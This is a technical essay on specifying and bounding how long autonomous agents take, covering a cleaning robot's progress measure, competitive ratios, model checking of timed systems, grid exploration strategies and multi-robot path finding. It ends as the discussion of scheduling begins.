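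The goal raises a more serious problem. Winikoff's robot aims for a map that shows no rubbish, but he later argues that the proper goal is a floor that has none. If the floor is already clean and the robot carries no load, the ideal sequence of actions is to do nothing, so the distance travelled is 0 units. The real robot has a blank map and must visit the other three cells to find out that they are clean, so it travels at least 3 units. No factor N is large enough to allow this, because N × 0 is always zero.

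Competitive analysis, the study of algorithms that must act before they know the whole problem, avoids this by adding a constant a:

cost(P) ≤ N × cost(B) + a

The competitive ratio of an agent is the smallest N for which this holds on every instance in the class, for some fixed a. Apart from the constant a, it is the largest ratio of the agent's cost to that of an ideal agent that knows the instance in advance. An algorithm's competitive ratio depends heavily on which instances the class contains.

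The basic robot chooses unexplored cells at random, so it may travel 5 units on a clean 2×2 floor, and *a* must be at least 5. On a clean floor with 100 cells, any robot with a blank map has to travel at least 99 units, so *a* has to grow with the number of cells rather than stay constant. In practice, the owner would ask the robot to travel at most N times the best cleaning distance, plus an allowance for inspecting the floor.

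Another option is to require both a clean floor and a map showing that it is clean. The ideal robot then also has to visit every unexplored cell, so its best time is no longer zero when the floor is already clean. This seems a fairer comparison, because it doesn't penalise the real robot for checking.

Even after these repairs, the owner can't turn the factor into minutes without knowing the best possible time, which may be hard to calculate. If the robot can carry all the rubbish at once, finding the best route is a form of the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest tour through a set of places. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case.

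### Success only where it is possible

Winikoff also considers "eventually" too strong in one respect, because it requires the robot to succeed even where no robot could. Something may block the way to part of the floor, or the rubbish may be too far away for the robot's supply of fuel. A proof that the robot always cleans such a floor can't exist, however good the program is. He therefore proposes that the agent must succeed only where success is possible:

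(I ∧ ∃A ∈ A*: [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

I stands for the assumptions about the starting state, ∧ means "and", and ∃A ∈ A* means "there is a sequence of actions A". The dynamic logic expression [A]G means that G must hold after A. So if the assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program has to achieve it too.

Winikoff himself raises an objection to this. Suppose that a large prize lies behind one of two doors, and an agent may open only one of them. Opening the right door wins the prize, so success is possible under the formula and the agent must succeed. But the agent doesn't know which door to choose. Winikoff believes that a correct definition of "possible" must represent the information available to the agent, but he doesn't work one out.

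One way to do so is to replace the sequence of actions with a strategy, a rule that chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far. Success then counts as possible if a single strategy works in all the situations the agent can't tell apart at the start. No strategy does this with the two doors, so the agent isn't required to win. If it could look through the keyholes first, such a strategy would exist, and the agent would have to use it.

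However, this definition can be too lenient. A robot that starts with a blank map can't rule out that a cell is blocked. No strategy can clean the whole floor if one is, so success never counts as possible, and the robot is allowed to stay in its corner even when every path is open.

*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) considers each course of events separately. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) explains the idea with a coffee machine, which can't keep making coffee if its user never refills the water. The machine must meet its specification only for those sequences of user behaviour for which some sequence of machine behaviour would meet it. This works well for the coffee machine but doesn't help with the two doors. Wherever the prize is, one of the choices would have been right, so the agent has to win in both cases, which no agent can do.

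A third approach, best-effort synthesis, compares the agent with other programs that have the same information. A program does its best if no other program succeeds in all the same situations and in at least one more. An agent facing the two doors may open either, but it may not walk away. A robot with a blank map has to try to clean the floor, because it would succeed if nothing blocked the way. A robot that sets off without enough fuel is not doing its best if another program would refuel first and succeed in all the same situations and more.

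None of these conditions limits how long the agent may keep trying when success is impossible. If a cell is out of reach, a robot that searches forever for a way in satisfies Winikoff's formula, because the "if" part is false. His factor N would instead require the robot to stop before it moved, because his definition counts every sequence of actions as a solution when the goal is out of reach, which makes doing nothing the best one.

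An owner would want something between the two, such as a requirement that the robot either clean the floor or report within a stated time that it can't. She may also want it to clean the cells it can reach even when one is out of reach, which the goal of a completely clean floor doesn't require. Each addition makes the specification longer. Winikoff expected even his own version to be considerably harder to verify than "eventually", though he had not yet tried verifying it.

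## Proving an upper bound on the number of steps

Winikoff's proof that the robot eventually finishes relies on the measure M, which falls as the robot works and cannot go below zero. The proof also shows how much each kind of action lowers M, so it already implies an upper bound on the number of actions: the starting value of M divided by the smallest possible decrease. Winikoff did not calculate this bound.

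### Reading the bound off M

Take the 2×2 floor with at most three units of rubbish in a cell, a blank map, and a robot that holds one unit. Each of the four unexplored cells counts as 3 + 1 = 4, and the load counts as one half, so M starts at

1/2 + 4 × 4 = 16.5

Each sensing, picking or dropping action lowers M by at least 1/2, so the robot can perform at most 33 of these actions. It performs one after every move, so it makes at most 33 moves. Each move on this floor covers at most 2 units, so the robot travels at most 66 units in total.

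The calculation works for any rectangular floor. If the floor has L cells with at most N units in each, and the robot starts with a load of h, it performs at most

h + 2L(N + 1)

actions other than moves, and at most as many moves. Multiplying this number by the longest distance between two cells gives a limit on the distance.

This bound is far tighter than the one from counting states. For a robot with a capacity of 4 on the 2×2 floor, counting states gave a limit of 3.2 million actions, or just over a year at ten seconds per action. If that robot starts with a full load, M is 18, so it performs at most 72 actions, which would take 12 minutes. Its longest possible run is 20 actions.

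The distance bound of 66 is also too high, since the true worst case is 26. That worst case occurs when the robot can carry one unit, starts with a full load in the corner opposite the only bin, and finds three units in every other cell. Suppose that the bin's own cell contains three units as well, which adds actions but no distance. The 40 units of slack then come from three places:

- **Sensing.** The calculation assumes that every action lowers M by only 1/2, but sensing lowers it by at least 1. The robot senses four times, so it performs 29 actions other than moves, not 33. Allowing for four fewer moves takes 8 units off the bound.
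- **Actions without a move.** Ten of the 29 actions do not directly follow a move, because the robot is already in the right cell. For example, it picks up a unit straight after sensing it. There are therefore only 19 moves, which takes off another 20 units.
- **Short moves.** Twelve of the 19 moves go to a neighbouring cell and cover 1 unit instead of 2, which takes off the last 12.

The slack from sensing is easy to remove by changing the measure. If an unexplored cell counts as N + 1/2 instead of N + 1, sensing still lowers M by at least 1/2, and the rest of the proof stays the same. M now starts at 14.5, so the limit is exactly 29 actions other than moves, and the distance is at most 58. The robot's program hasn't changed, so a loose bound may only be the result of a poor measure.

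The remaining slack is harder to remove because M does not include the position of the robot or the bin. An exact distance formula needs both, as well as the robot's capacity.

### Ranking functions

Computer scientists call a progress measure like M a ranking function. Its value falls with every step or every pass through a loop, and it need not be a single number.

Alan Turing described the idea in a 1949 talk, using a program that calculates factorials by repeated addition. He suggested two measures. The first orders states as a dictionary orders words, by the number of multiplications remaining and then, if those are equal, by the number of additions remaining. The second combines the same counters into a single whole number, giving the outer counter a weight of 2⁸⁰ and the next one a weight of 2⁴⁰. For the factorial of 10, this number starts at about 10²⁵, although the program needs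 only 45 additions. Floyd's 1967 method extended such proofs to programs in general.

A dictionary ordering can prove that a program finishes without giving a bound on its number of steps. Suppose a robot has five closed rooms to clean and doesn't know how much rubbish is in them. Its measure is a pair: the number of unopened rooms and the units of rubbish left in the current room. The pair starts at (5, 0). If the first room contains a million units, opening it changes the pair to (4, 1,000,000), which is lower in dictionary order because 4 is less than 5. Every later action also lowers the pair, and no such pair can fall forever, so the robot finishes. But no fixed number of actions is enough for every set of rooms.

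If the owner knows that no room contains more than K units, the limit is 5(K + 1) actions, with one to open each of the five rooms and up to K to empty it. Deriving a bound from a progress measure therefore requires a known starting value and a minimum decrease per step, both of which M has if N is known.

### Finding a bound automatically

Cost analysis tools search for ranking functions and turn them into formulas for the running time. A common approach starts with a formula that has unknown coefficients, such as

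f = ax + by + c

where x and y are variables in the program. The tool then looks for values of a, b and c that keep f from becoming negative while the loop runs and lower it by at least 1 in every pass. If the loop only adds and subtracts, these conditions reduce to linear inequalities, which software can solve quickly.

For example, a loop may run while x is less than y and add 2 to x in each pass. The function f = (y − x)/2 meets both conditions, so the number of passes is at most (y − x)/2, rounded up. If each pass takes three actions, the tool multiplies this bound by three. For a loop inside another loop, it first bounds the inner loop, then includes that bound when counting the actions in each outer pass. The result is a formula in the size of the input, so it covers inputs of every size.

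No tool can find a bound for every program that finishes, because this would contradict the undecidability of the halting problem. Even when a tool finds one, multiplying the bounds of nested loops can produce a large overestimate. Here is a loop in which a robot visits n cells, picks up one unit in each, and empties its load one unit at a time whenever it finds a bin:

```
load = 0
for each of n cells:
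    pick up one unit; load = load + 1
    if the cell has a bin:
        while load > 0:
            drop one unit; load = load - 1
```

The robot can only drop units it has picked up. With 100 cells it makes at most 100 picks, so it also makes at most 100 drops, and 200 actions are enough. Bounding the drops at each cell separately gives a much looser limit. The robot may have to drop as many as n units at a single cell, and multiplying this by the number of cells gives n² drops, or 10,000 for 100 cells.

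Amortised analysis arrives at this lower figure by spreading the cost of expensive steps over the cheap ones that make them possible. It charges two actions for each pick, one for the pick itself and one in advance for the later drop. The same idea gives a ranking function:

R = 2 × (cells left to visit) + load

A pick lowers the first term by 2 and raises the load by 1, and a drop lowers the load by 1. R therefore falls by exactly 1 with every action, starting from 2n. Winikoff's M uses the term h/2 in a similar way. M falls by 1/2 when the robot picks up a unit and by another 1/2 when the robot drops it.

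The limit of 200 actions covers the whole run, so dividing it by the number of cells doesn't give a limit for each cell. If the only bin is in the last cell, the robot needs 101 actions there. Someone waiting at that cell would need a separate bound.

Finding a measure is usually much harder than checking one. A checker only has to confirm that every step lowers the measure and that the measure cannot fall forever, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model proposed it. A careful checker would have rejected Winikoff's first version of the proof, which left out the assumptions that the floor has a bin and that the map is correct.

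### Exploring every timed run

Model checking is a way to obtain a bound without inventing a measure. A model checker is a program that works out every state a model can reach from its initial state. Answering questions about time requires a model that describes how long things take.

A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to be within a range, and can reset it to zero. For example, a cleaning robot may reset a clock when it sets off and arrive when the clock is between 8 and 12 seconds. A second clock, which is never reset, measures the whole run. A model checker can then determine whether this second clock can pass 600 seconds while the floor is still dirty.

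Clocks can have infinitely many readings, but the model checker groups those that no condition in the model distinguishes. This leaves a finite number of cases, which grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Such a program may still need exponential time.

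A model in the language Timed Rebeca consists of components that send each other messages. *Timed Rebeca schedulability and deadlock freedom analysis* (Khamespanah, Sirjani and colleagues, 2015) describes the language's three timing constructs. *Delay* sets how long a component spends on a piece of work, *after* sets how long a message takes to arrive, and *deadline* sets when a message expires. The researchers' tool reports an error if any component misses a deadline or if no component has a message left to handle.

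A deadline in Timed Rebeca limits when the work starts, not when it ends. In one Timed Rebeca example, a ticket office has to start on a request within five time units and takes three to issue a ticket. A customer's agent could therefore wait eight time units for the ticket without any missed deadline.

A model that runs forever would have infinitely many states if each one included the current time. Khamespanah and colleagues avoid this by treating two states as the same if they differ only by a shift in time. For example, a ticket office whose only request is two time units old is in the same state at time 40 as at time 70. This works well for deadlines that apply to each request separately. But to find how long a whole run takes, a tool would have to add up the time that passes between the merged states.

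### Drone teams and the cost of checking

In *Timed Multiset Rewriting and the Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems*, Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues (2016) study drones that have to keep recent photographs of several locations. A state in their model is a collection of facts with time stamps, such as "drone d1 is at position (1, 2) with 10 units of energy at time 4". One rule advances the time by one unit. The other rules describe actions, which replace some facts with new ones.

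To prevent endless activity within a single moment, they place three restrictions on every action:

- It creates as many facts as it removes.
- It removes only facts whose time stamp is not in the future.
- It gives at least one new fact a time stamp in the future.

Each action therefore reduces the number of facts available for removal until time advances. This number is a progress measure, and it limits a model with m facts to fewer than m actions per time unit. Kanovich and colleagues conclude that a run of n time units has at most (n + 2)m + n steps. For example, a model with five facts (two drones, two locations and the current time) takes at most 610 steps in 100 time units.

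Realizability means that the drones can meet their goal in at least one run, and survivability means that they meet it in every run. Runs can differ because of winds and the drones' own choices. *On the Complexity of Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (Kanovich, Ban Kirigin and colleagues, 2021) adds a property called reliability, which requires that drones that have met the goal so far always have some way to keep meeting it. The table shows how hard each property is to check, assuming a limit on the size of facts.

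| Property | No time limit | First n time units only |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Reliability | PSPACE-complete | in Π₂ᵖ |
| Survivability | PSPACE-complete | in Δ₂ᵖ, and at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP |

NP contains the problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and coNP those for which it can quickly check a counterexample. Δ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are somewhat larger classes that still lie within PSPACE. Most researchers believe all four classes are easier than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

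A time limit helps because it also limits the length of a run. A short run can serve as evidence, since a program can check step by step that no photograph was ever too old. The shortest run that settles the question may be exponentially long if there is no time limit. Without the restrictions on actions and on the size of facts, no program can answer these questions in every case.

Kanovich and colleagues also tested the method with a tool called Maude. On a 10×10 grid with four locations, one drone could keep every photograph at most 90 time units old, but could not meet a limit of 70. Two drones could meet a limit of 50 but not 40. On a 20×20 grid with nine locations, two drones needed batteries of 500 units to meet a limit of 180, while three could meet it with batteries of 150 units. Each check took between 0.3 and 71 seconds.

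A successful check covered every run of the model for four times the permitted age of a photograph, or 360 time units for the single drone. It does not rule out later failures. The drones also followed a fixed strategy, choosing only among the actions it ranked highest. This is probably why the successful check with three drones visited only 2,193 states, although the model could in theory have more than 10³⁷.

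### Cleaning robots that wait for each other

Some models are so large that their designers can only simulate them. *The Cooperative Cleaners Case Study* (Tapia Tarifa, 2013) models a group of cleaning robots in Real-Time ABS, a language for describing timed concurrent systems. Each robot sees only the tiles around it. The robots move clockwise along the edge of the dirty area and clean it from the outside in. A robot does not clean a tile if doing so would split the remaining dirty area in two, and it sometimes has to wait for other robots nearby.

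The table shows how many time steps the robots needed in the simulations.

| Floor | One robot | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 36 | 31 | never finished |
| 10×10 | 140 | 129 | never finished |
| 20×20 | 580 | 587 | not reported |

On the 5×5 floor, three robots cleaned 20 tiles in 23 steps and then got into a livelock, moving around the last five tiles without cleaning any of them. After 12 more steps, each robot was back where it had been at step 24, and the cycle began again. The number of dirty tiles seems a natural progress measure for this system, but it can't give a time bound with three robots because there is no limit on the number of steps between one cleaned tile and the next.

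Tapia Tarifa traced the livelock to the rules for waiting. When she switched them off, two robots needed 26 steps for the 5×5 floor and three needed 18, although they cleaned many tiles twice. She had adapted these rules because the published description of the robots' behaviour was unclear, so the livelock may come from her model rather than the original design.

A simulation normally covers only one of many possible runs. But Tapia Tarifa believes that her robots always behave the same way from the same starting position. If so, one simulation would be enough to establish the number of steps for its particular floor and team, though not for other floors. Simulations of a 40×40 floor failed because the tool had trouble handling the amount of data. She also mentions that other researchers used timed automata to check a related system with two robots, but only on 16 tiles. COSTA, a cost analysis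 tool, supported the basic ABS language at the time, but not the version with time.

### From one grid size to all of them

Her figures show that generalising from one floor to the next is risky. A second robot saves 5 steps on the 5×5 floor and 11 on the 10×10 floor, but adds 7 on the 20×20 floor.

For a model checker, a larger floor is a different model, with states the smaller one does not have. A program can work correctly until some number in it becomes too large. Winikoff recounts a well-known case in binary search, a method for finding an entry in a sorted list. The version in Java's standard library found the middle of a section of the list by adding the positions of the section's two ends and dividing by two. In very long lists, the sum exceeded the largest number the program could store. The error went unnoticed for years, and checking every list of up to a thousand entries would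 not have revealed it.

Small cases can still be useful for finding mistakes because, according to a rule of thumb known as the shallow scope hypothesis, many errors in a model appear in small examples. But this doesn't help with the longest running time, which usually grows with the size of the floor, as the robot's worst-case distance did when Winikoff added two cells.

Checking larger and larger floors exhaustively soon becomes impractical. Winikoff ran his robot from all 35,840,000 starting configurations on the 2×2 floor, including those with a wrong map, in just under 44 minutes. A 3×3 floor has about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ such configurations, which would take more than 1,300 years at the same speed.

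A program that checks all floor sizes at once would be better. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments*, prove that such a program is impossible in general, even for a single agent on an empty floor. Their proof uses a counter machine, a simple computer with two counters. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and check whether a counter is zero. No program can decide for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

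An agent that can move exactly one cell at a time can imitate this machine. Its distance from the western wall represents one counter, and its distance from the southern wall represents the other. The agent moves one cell east to add 1 to the first counter, and it tests whether that counter is zero by checking whether it is at the western wall. It gives up if the floor is too small for the counters' values, but it gets further on a larger floor. The agent therefore reaches its "stopped" state on some floor if and only if the machine stops. A program that could predict this for all agents and all floor sizes could also determine whether any given counter machine stops, which no program can do.

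Replacing exact steps with commands such as "go to the next corner" does not help if the number of obstacles is unlimited. In a city with a regular street grid, the agent can count blocks instead of cells.

Aminof and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the number of obstacles is limited and agents move only relative to other things, as in "go east until you are past this wall". The obstacles' size and position may still vary. A program can then check all floor sizes at once, even for several agents, and the problem is in PSPACE. For example, the program could verify that a guard who starts in one corner always walks along every wall, however large the building is.

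This method does not provide time bounds. Aminof and colleagues consider only whether agents complete a task, and a command like "go east until you are past this wall" counts as one step whether the wall is two metres or two kilometres long.

Winikoff's robot doesn't meet the restrictions, because it drives to particular cells and stores a map that grows with the floor. But the impossibility result only rules out a single program that can deal with every agent. It doesn't rule out a proof for one particular agent, and the bound from M holds for this robot on every floor. On a 10×10 floor with at most three units of rubbish in a cell and a starting load of one, the robot makes at most 801 moves and performs at most 801 other actions. Each move covers at most 18 units of distance, so the robot travels at most 14,418 units. To calculate this figure, the owner must know in advance how much rubbish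 a cell can contain.

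## How the bound depends on the problem instance

For the 10×10 floor, the progress measure M gives a limit of 14,418 units whether the bin is in the middle of the room or in a corner, although the robot needs to drive much less when the bin is in the middle.

### The cleaning robot's exact distance

Suppose the floor has one bin and every other cell contains rubbish. The basic robot starts at the bin with no load and a blank map. Wherever it drives, it finds rubbish, picks up as much as it can carry and returns to the bin. So every journey goes from the bin to one cell and back, and the robot's random choices only change the order.

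If a cell ℓ contains m(ℓ) units and the robot can carry c, it needs m(ℓ)/c trips, rounded up. If d(ℓ) is the distance from the cell to the bin, the robot travels

D = Σ 2 × ⌈m(ℓ)/c⌉ × d(ℓ)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A robot that starts in another cell with a load has to deliver it first, which adds the distance from that cell to the bin. If it starts there without a load, it saves the same distance, because it doesn't have to drive out for its first pick.

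On the 2×2 grid with three units per cell and a capacity of one, the formula gives 2 × 3 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 24. Starting with a load in the far corner adds 2, for a total of 26, the value Winikoff measured.

On the 3×2 grid, the distances to a corner bin add up to 9, so the trips come to 54. A loaded start in the far corner adds 3, for a total of 57, but Winikoff reports a maximum of 56, probably because his program didn't try every starting cell. He ran 917,504 configurations. Dividing by the 4⁶ ways to distribute the rubbish and the 14 combinations of capacity and load leaves 16 for the starting cell and the number of bins. 16 is not divisible by six, the number of cells in this grid, but it is divisible by four, the number in the smaller grid. If he tried only the four starting cells from the smaller grid, he left out the far corner, so the longest first leg was 2 and the total was 56. The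 true worst case would then be 57.

On an n×n floor with the bin in a corner, the distances from the cells to the bin add up to n²(n − 1). With three units per cell and a capacity of one, the robot travels a total distance of 6n²(n − 1), or 5,400 for n = 10. The table shows how this figure changes with the instance.

| Instance | Distance |
|---|---|
| 10×10, bin in a corner, capacity 1 | 5,400 |
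| Same, but with the bin in one of the four central cells | 3,000 |
| Same as the first row, but with capacity 2 | 3,600 |
| Same as the first row, but with capacity 3 or more | 1,800 |
| 20×20, bin in a corner, capacity 1 | 45,600 |

Doubling the capacity reduces the distance by only a third, since a cell with three units still needs two trips. The 20×20 floor has four times as many cells as the 10×10 floor but requires more than eight times the distance, because the cells are also farther from the bin.

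The total amount of rubbish does not reliably predict the distance the robot must travel. The 10×10 floor in the first row has 297 units of rubbish outside the bin's cell. Fetching them one at a time would take 10,692 units of distance if they all lay in the far corner, but 594 if they all lay next to the bin. In both cases, the robot would also have to explore the clean cells.

Clean cells make the distance depend on the robot's random choices again, but the formula still gives an upper limit if each clean cell counts as one trip, because driving straight from a clean cell to another cell is never longer than going via the bin. So for every 10×10 floor with one corner bin and at most three units per cell, the distance is at most 5,400 plus a first leg of at most 18. This is a little over a third of the limit from M.

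### Comparing the robot with an ideal one

A similar calculation gives a lower limit for any robot that starts at the bin without a load. A round trip that collects rubbish from cell ℓ covers at least 2d(ℓ). The robot carries at most c units on it, so each unit from that cell accounts for at least 2d(ℓ)/c of the distance. Even an ideal robot must therefore travel at least

Σ 2 × m(ℓ) × d(ℓ) / c

This lower limit equals the basic robot's distance when the rubbish in every cell is a multiple of the capacity. No robot could travel less than 5,400 in the first row of the table, or less than 1,800 with a capacity of exactly 3. The basic robot wastes the most distance when it drives all the way out for a single unit, but even then it travels at most c times the lower limit. On a fully dirty floor of any size, the basic robot with a capacity of 4 therefore travels at most four times as far as an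 ideal one.

But no constant factor works for robots of every capacity. Suppose each cell contains one unit, the robot can carry all of them, and n is even. The basic robot still returns to the bin after every pick, so it travels a distance of 2n²(n − 1). An ideal robot drives a circuit through all n² cells and back to the bin, a distance of n². The ratio is 2(n − 1), which exceeds any factor N the owner allows once the floor is large enough. It is 18 for a 10×10 floor and 198 for a 100×100 floor.

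Winikoff suggests two improvements: the robot should keep collecting until it is full, and it should choose the nearest suitable cell. The first, as he describes it, changes only the rules for driving to known rubbish and picking it up, so the robot must still be empty before it drives to an unexplored cell. A robot with a blank map usually knows of no other rubbish after cleaning a cell, so it still goes back to the bin. His measurements fit this explanation, since the average distance on the 2×2 grid was 6.23 with only the first improvement and 6.18 for the basic robot.

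If the exploration rule also allows a partial load, the robot behaves as intended. On the floor with one unit per cell, it always drives to the nearest uncleaned cell and returns to the bin at the end. This is the nearest-neighbour rule for the travelling salesman problem. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proved in 1977 that with p places to visit, the rule produces a tour at most (⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1)/2 times as long as the shortest one, provided that going directly between two places is never longer than a detour. This factor is 4 for a 10×10 floor and 7.5 for a 100×100 floor. It grows with the floor, but far more slowly than 2(n − 1).

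A robot with enough capacity could do even better by ignoring the rubbish when it chooses its route. If it always drives the same circuit through every cell, it travels n² units on any n×n floor with even n. A robot that starts with a blank map must travel at least n² − 1 units just to inspect the floor, so the circuit is at most one unit longer than necessary. The distance is also easy to bound, because nothing the robot finds can change its route.

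### Exploring a room of unknown shape

A robot needs a map of the walls to drive a fixed circuit. *Exploring Grid Polygons Online* (Icking, Klein and colleagues, 2005) studies a robot without one. In each cell, it sees only which of the four neighbouring cells are free. It starts beside an outer wall and must visit every free cell, then return to its start. This takes at least as many steps as there are free cells, except in a room with a single cell.

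The simplest method is depth-first search. The robot moves to an unvisited neighbouring cell whenever there is one, and otherwise retraces its steps until it finds one. Each cell except the first adds two steps, one to enter it and one to back out, so a room with C cells takes 2C − 2 steps.

Icking and colleagues improve on this with a strategy called SmartDFS. It follows the left-hand wall, or the edge of the area already visited, and works inwards in layers. Instead of retracing its steps, the robot takes the shortest known way to the next cell that still has unvisited neighbours. If the unvisited area splits into two parts, it usually explores the part farther from the start first, so that it doesn't have to come back for it later. In a room without obstacles, the number of steps S satisfies

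S ≤ C + E/2 − 3

where E is the perimeter, counted in cell edges. The formula can give quite different limits for rooms of the same area, as the table shows for 100 cells.

| Room | Perimeter | SmartDFS, at most | Shortest possible tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 40 | 117 | 100 |
| 4×25 | 58 | 126 | 100 |
| 2×50 | 104 | 149 | 100 |
| 1×100 | 202 | 198 | 198 |

A robot that starts at one end of the one-cell-wide corridor has to go back the way it came, even if it has a complete map. Obstacles raise the limit to C + E/2 + 3H + W − 2, where H is the number of obstacles and W measures how winding the room is.

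Another method, by Gabriely and Rimon, groups the cells into two-by-two blocks and joins the blocks with a spanning tree, a network of lines without loops. The robot drives around the tree, keeping it on one side, and needs at most C + B steps, where B is the number of cells that touch a wall or obstacle, including at a corner. For the 10×10 room, the bound is 136 steps. Icking and colleagues found that their own bound is lower except in corridors of width one.

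Obstacles make a large difference to the competitive ratio. Depth-first search takes at most twice as many steps as a robot with a map would need, and Icking and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a better factor if the room may contain obstacles. In their proof, an adversary chooses the room's layout as the robot explores it. The robot starts in a long corridor that is one cell wide. Suppose it explores in both directions and returns to its start after seeing R cells. The adversary then adds exactly one more cell at each end and closes the corridor. The robot has already walked about 2R steps and needs another 2R, whereas with a map it would have needed only 2R in total. If the robot concentrates on one end instead, the adversary makes the corridor fork and loop round to the other end, and the robot again walks about twice as far as necessary.

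Nobody knows the best possible ratio for rooms without obstacles. SmartDFS achieves 4/3, and Kolenderska and colleagues improved this to 5/4 in 2010. They also proved that no strategy can beat 20/17, or about 1.176. In 2021, Wei and colleagues published a strategy with a claimed ratio of 7/6, or about 1.167, which would contradict that lower bound.

In *Simple grid polygon online exploration revisited*, Brock, Brückmann and colleagues (2024) found the error in Wei's proof. The proof leaves out narrow passages because earlier strategies explored them without wasted steps. But Wei's strategy sometimes departs from the left-hand rule, and narrow passages can then require extra steps. In one small room, it takes 26 steps where 22 are enough.

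A single room isn't enough to disprove a competitive ratio, because the definition allows a constant number of extra steps. Brock and colleagues therefore constructed arbitrarily large rooms and proved that no strategy can achieve a ratio below 13/11, or about 1.182. The best achievable ratio is between 13/11 and 5/4.

The ratio also depends on the exact task. Brock and colleagues point out that if the robot doesn't have to return to its start, no strategy can guarantee a ratio below 2, even without obstacles.

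The formula with area and perimeter is more useful to an owner than any of these ratios, because she can easily measure a room's area and perimeter. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate the shortest tour for every room, even without obstacles.

### Several robots and spreading dirt

With k robots and a map, one way to share the work is to cut the circuit into k stretches of nearly equal length. Each robot drives to the start of its stretch and then follows it. If the robots can pass each other and carry everything they find, they have visited every cell after at most

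D + ⌈C/k⌉ − 1

steps, where D is now the longest distance between two cells. On a 10×10 floor, this gives 67 steps for two robots and 27 for ten. Even with a hundred robots the bound is still 18, because a robot may have to cross the whole floor to reach its stretch. The number of robots divides only the cleaning, not the journey to the first cell.

Tapia Tarifa's two robots had no common plan and needed 129 steps on a floor of this size, nearly twice the bound for a team that divides the floor in advance.

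The number of robots matters even more when dirt spreads. Suppose that every *s* steps, each dirty cell on an open floor makes its four neighbours dirty. If S dirty cells occupy *a* rows and *b* columns, then S is at most *a × b*, so the larger of *a* and *b* is at least √S. In every occupied row, the cells just beyond the two outermost dirty cells become dirty, and the same happens in every occupied column. Each spread therefore adds at least 2√S dirty cells.

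Between two spreads, k robots can clean at most q = k × s cells, if each cleans one cell per step. At least S − q cells are still dirty when the next spread comes, and it adds at least 2√(S − q). If this is at least q, the dirty area is no smaller than before, and the same thing happens in every later round. The robots can never finish if

S ≥ q + q²/4

For example, suppose the dirt starts as a 12×12 patch and spreads every ten steps. Two robots clean at most 20 cells between spreads. The patch has 144 cells, which is more than the threshold of 20 + 20²/4 = 120, so two robots can never clean it, whatever strategy they use. For three robots the threshold is 255, so this argument doesn't show whether they can.

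When the dirt spreads, a late start can make the job impossible, whereas on a floor where it doesn't spread, a late start only postpones the finish by the length of the delay. Two robots may still be able to clean the spreading patch if they reach it while it has fewer than 120 cells.

### Fleets that have to share the road

The calculation for k cleaning robots assumed that they can pass each other. In a warehouse, robots often can't, so the time a robot needs depends on how many others are in its way.

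*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Okumura et al., 2019) presents PIBT, a method that guarantees that every robot arrives. PIBT plans one timestep at a time. Robots choose their next place in order of priority, and each tries to get closer to its destination. If a lower-priority robot is in the way, it has to move, and it temporarily takes on the priority of the robot behind it so that it can push others aside in turn. If it has nowhere to go, the robot behind it has to choose a different place.

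According to *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking* (2019), a robot's priority rises by 1 each timestep until it reaches its destination, then drops below 1. The robot that has waited longest therefore goes first.

This makes it possible to derive an arrival time. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) explains that on a suitable map, the robot with the highest priority can always move to whichever neighbouring place it wants, so it follows a shortest path. It arrives within diam(G) timesteps, where diam(G) is the diameter of the map, the longest of all the shortest paths between two places. Its priority then drops, and the robot that has waited longest among the others takes over. With |A| robots, each of them has reached its destination at least once after at most

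|A| × diam(G)

timesteps. On an open 100×100 grid, the diameter is 198, so the limit for 1,000 robots is 198,000 timesteps. At one second per timestep, that is 55 hours for a trip that would take at most 198 seconds on an empty floor. The bound is so high because the proof counts only the progress of one robot at a time, although many others are usually moving towards their destinations as well.

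The guarantee also requires any two neighbouring places to lie on a loop of at least three places. An open grid at least two cells wide meets this condition, but a dead-end corridor doesn't, because a robot at its closed end can't get out of the way of another robot coming in. A robot that has reached its destination may have to leave again to make room, so the bound doesn't guarantee that all robots will be at their destinations at the same time.

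Robots that must turn before driving in a new direction need longer. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) proves that, in an extended version of PIBT, the robot with the highest priority gets closer to its destination within three timesteps. The same reasoning gives a limit of 3 × |A| × diam(G), or 165 hours in the example.

Stopping to load or unload is a bigger problem. In *Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF*, Sanjay and Li (2026) prove that every robot arrives in finite time under their planner, PUSH, but only if robots spend no time working at their destinations. They warn that the guarantee may otherwise fail, both for PUSH and for the extended version of PIBT. In PUSH, other robots can't push a loading robot aside, so it may block even the robot with the highest priority. Most warehouse robots have to stop for loading, so a warehouse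 owner can't rely on the proof alone.

The bound depends on the task as well as the map. *Polynomial-time Configuration Generator for Connected Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) considers interchangeable robots that can take any destination but must stay connected as a group. In one instance, even the best possible plan takes diam(G) + |A| − 1 timesteps, where diam(G) is the diameter of the map's graph and |A| is the number of robots. In another, two timesteps are enough, but the paper's algorithm, PULL, needs about |A|/2, or around 50 for 100 robots. Like the basic cleaning robot, PULL is not guaranteed to finish within a constant multiple of the best possible time on every instance.

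### Schedules that get longer when jobs get shorter

For Winikoff's other example, the manufacturing scheduler, the instance consists of jobs, machines and rules about which jobs have to wait for others. A simple scheduler keeps a fixed list of jobs and, whenever a machine is free, starts the first job on the list that is ready. In 1966, Ronald Graham proved that on m identical machines, such a schedule takes at most 2 − 1/m times as long as the best possible one.

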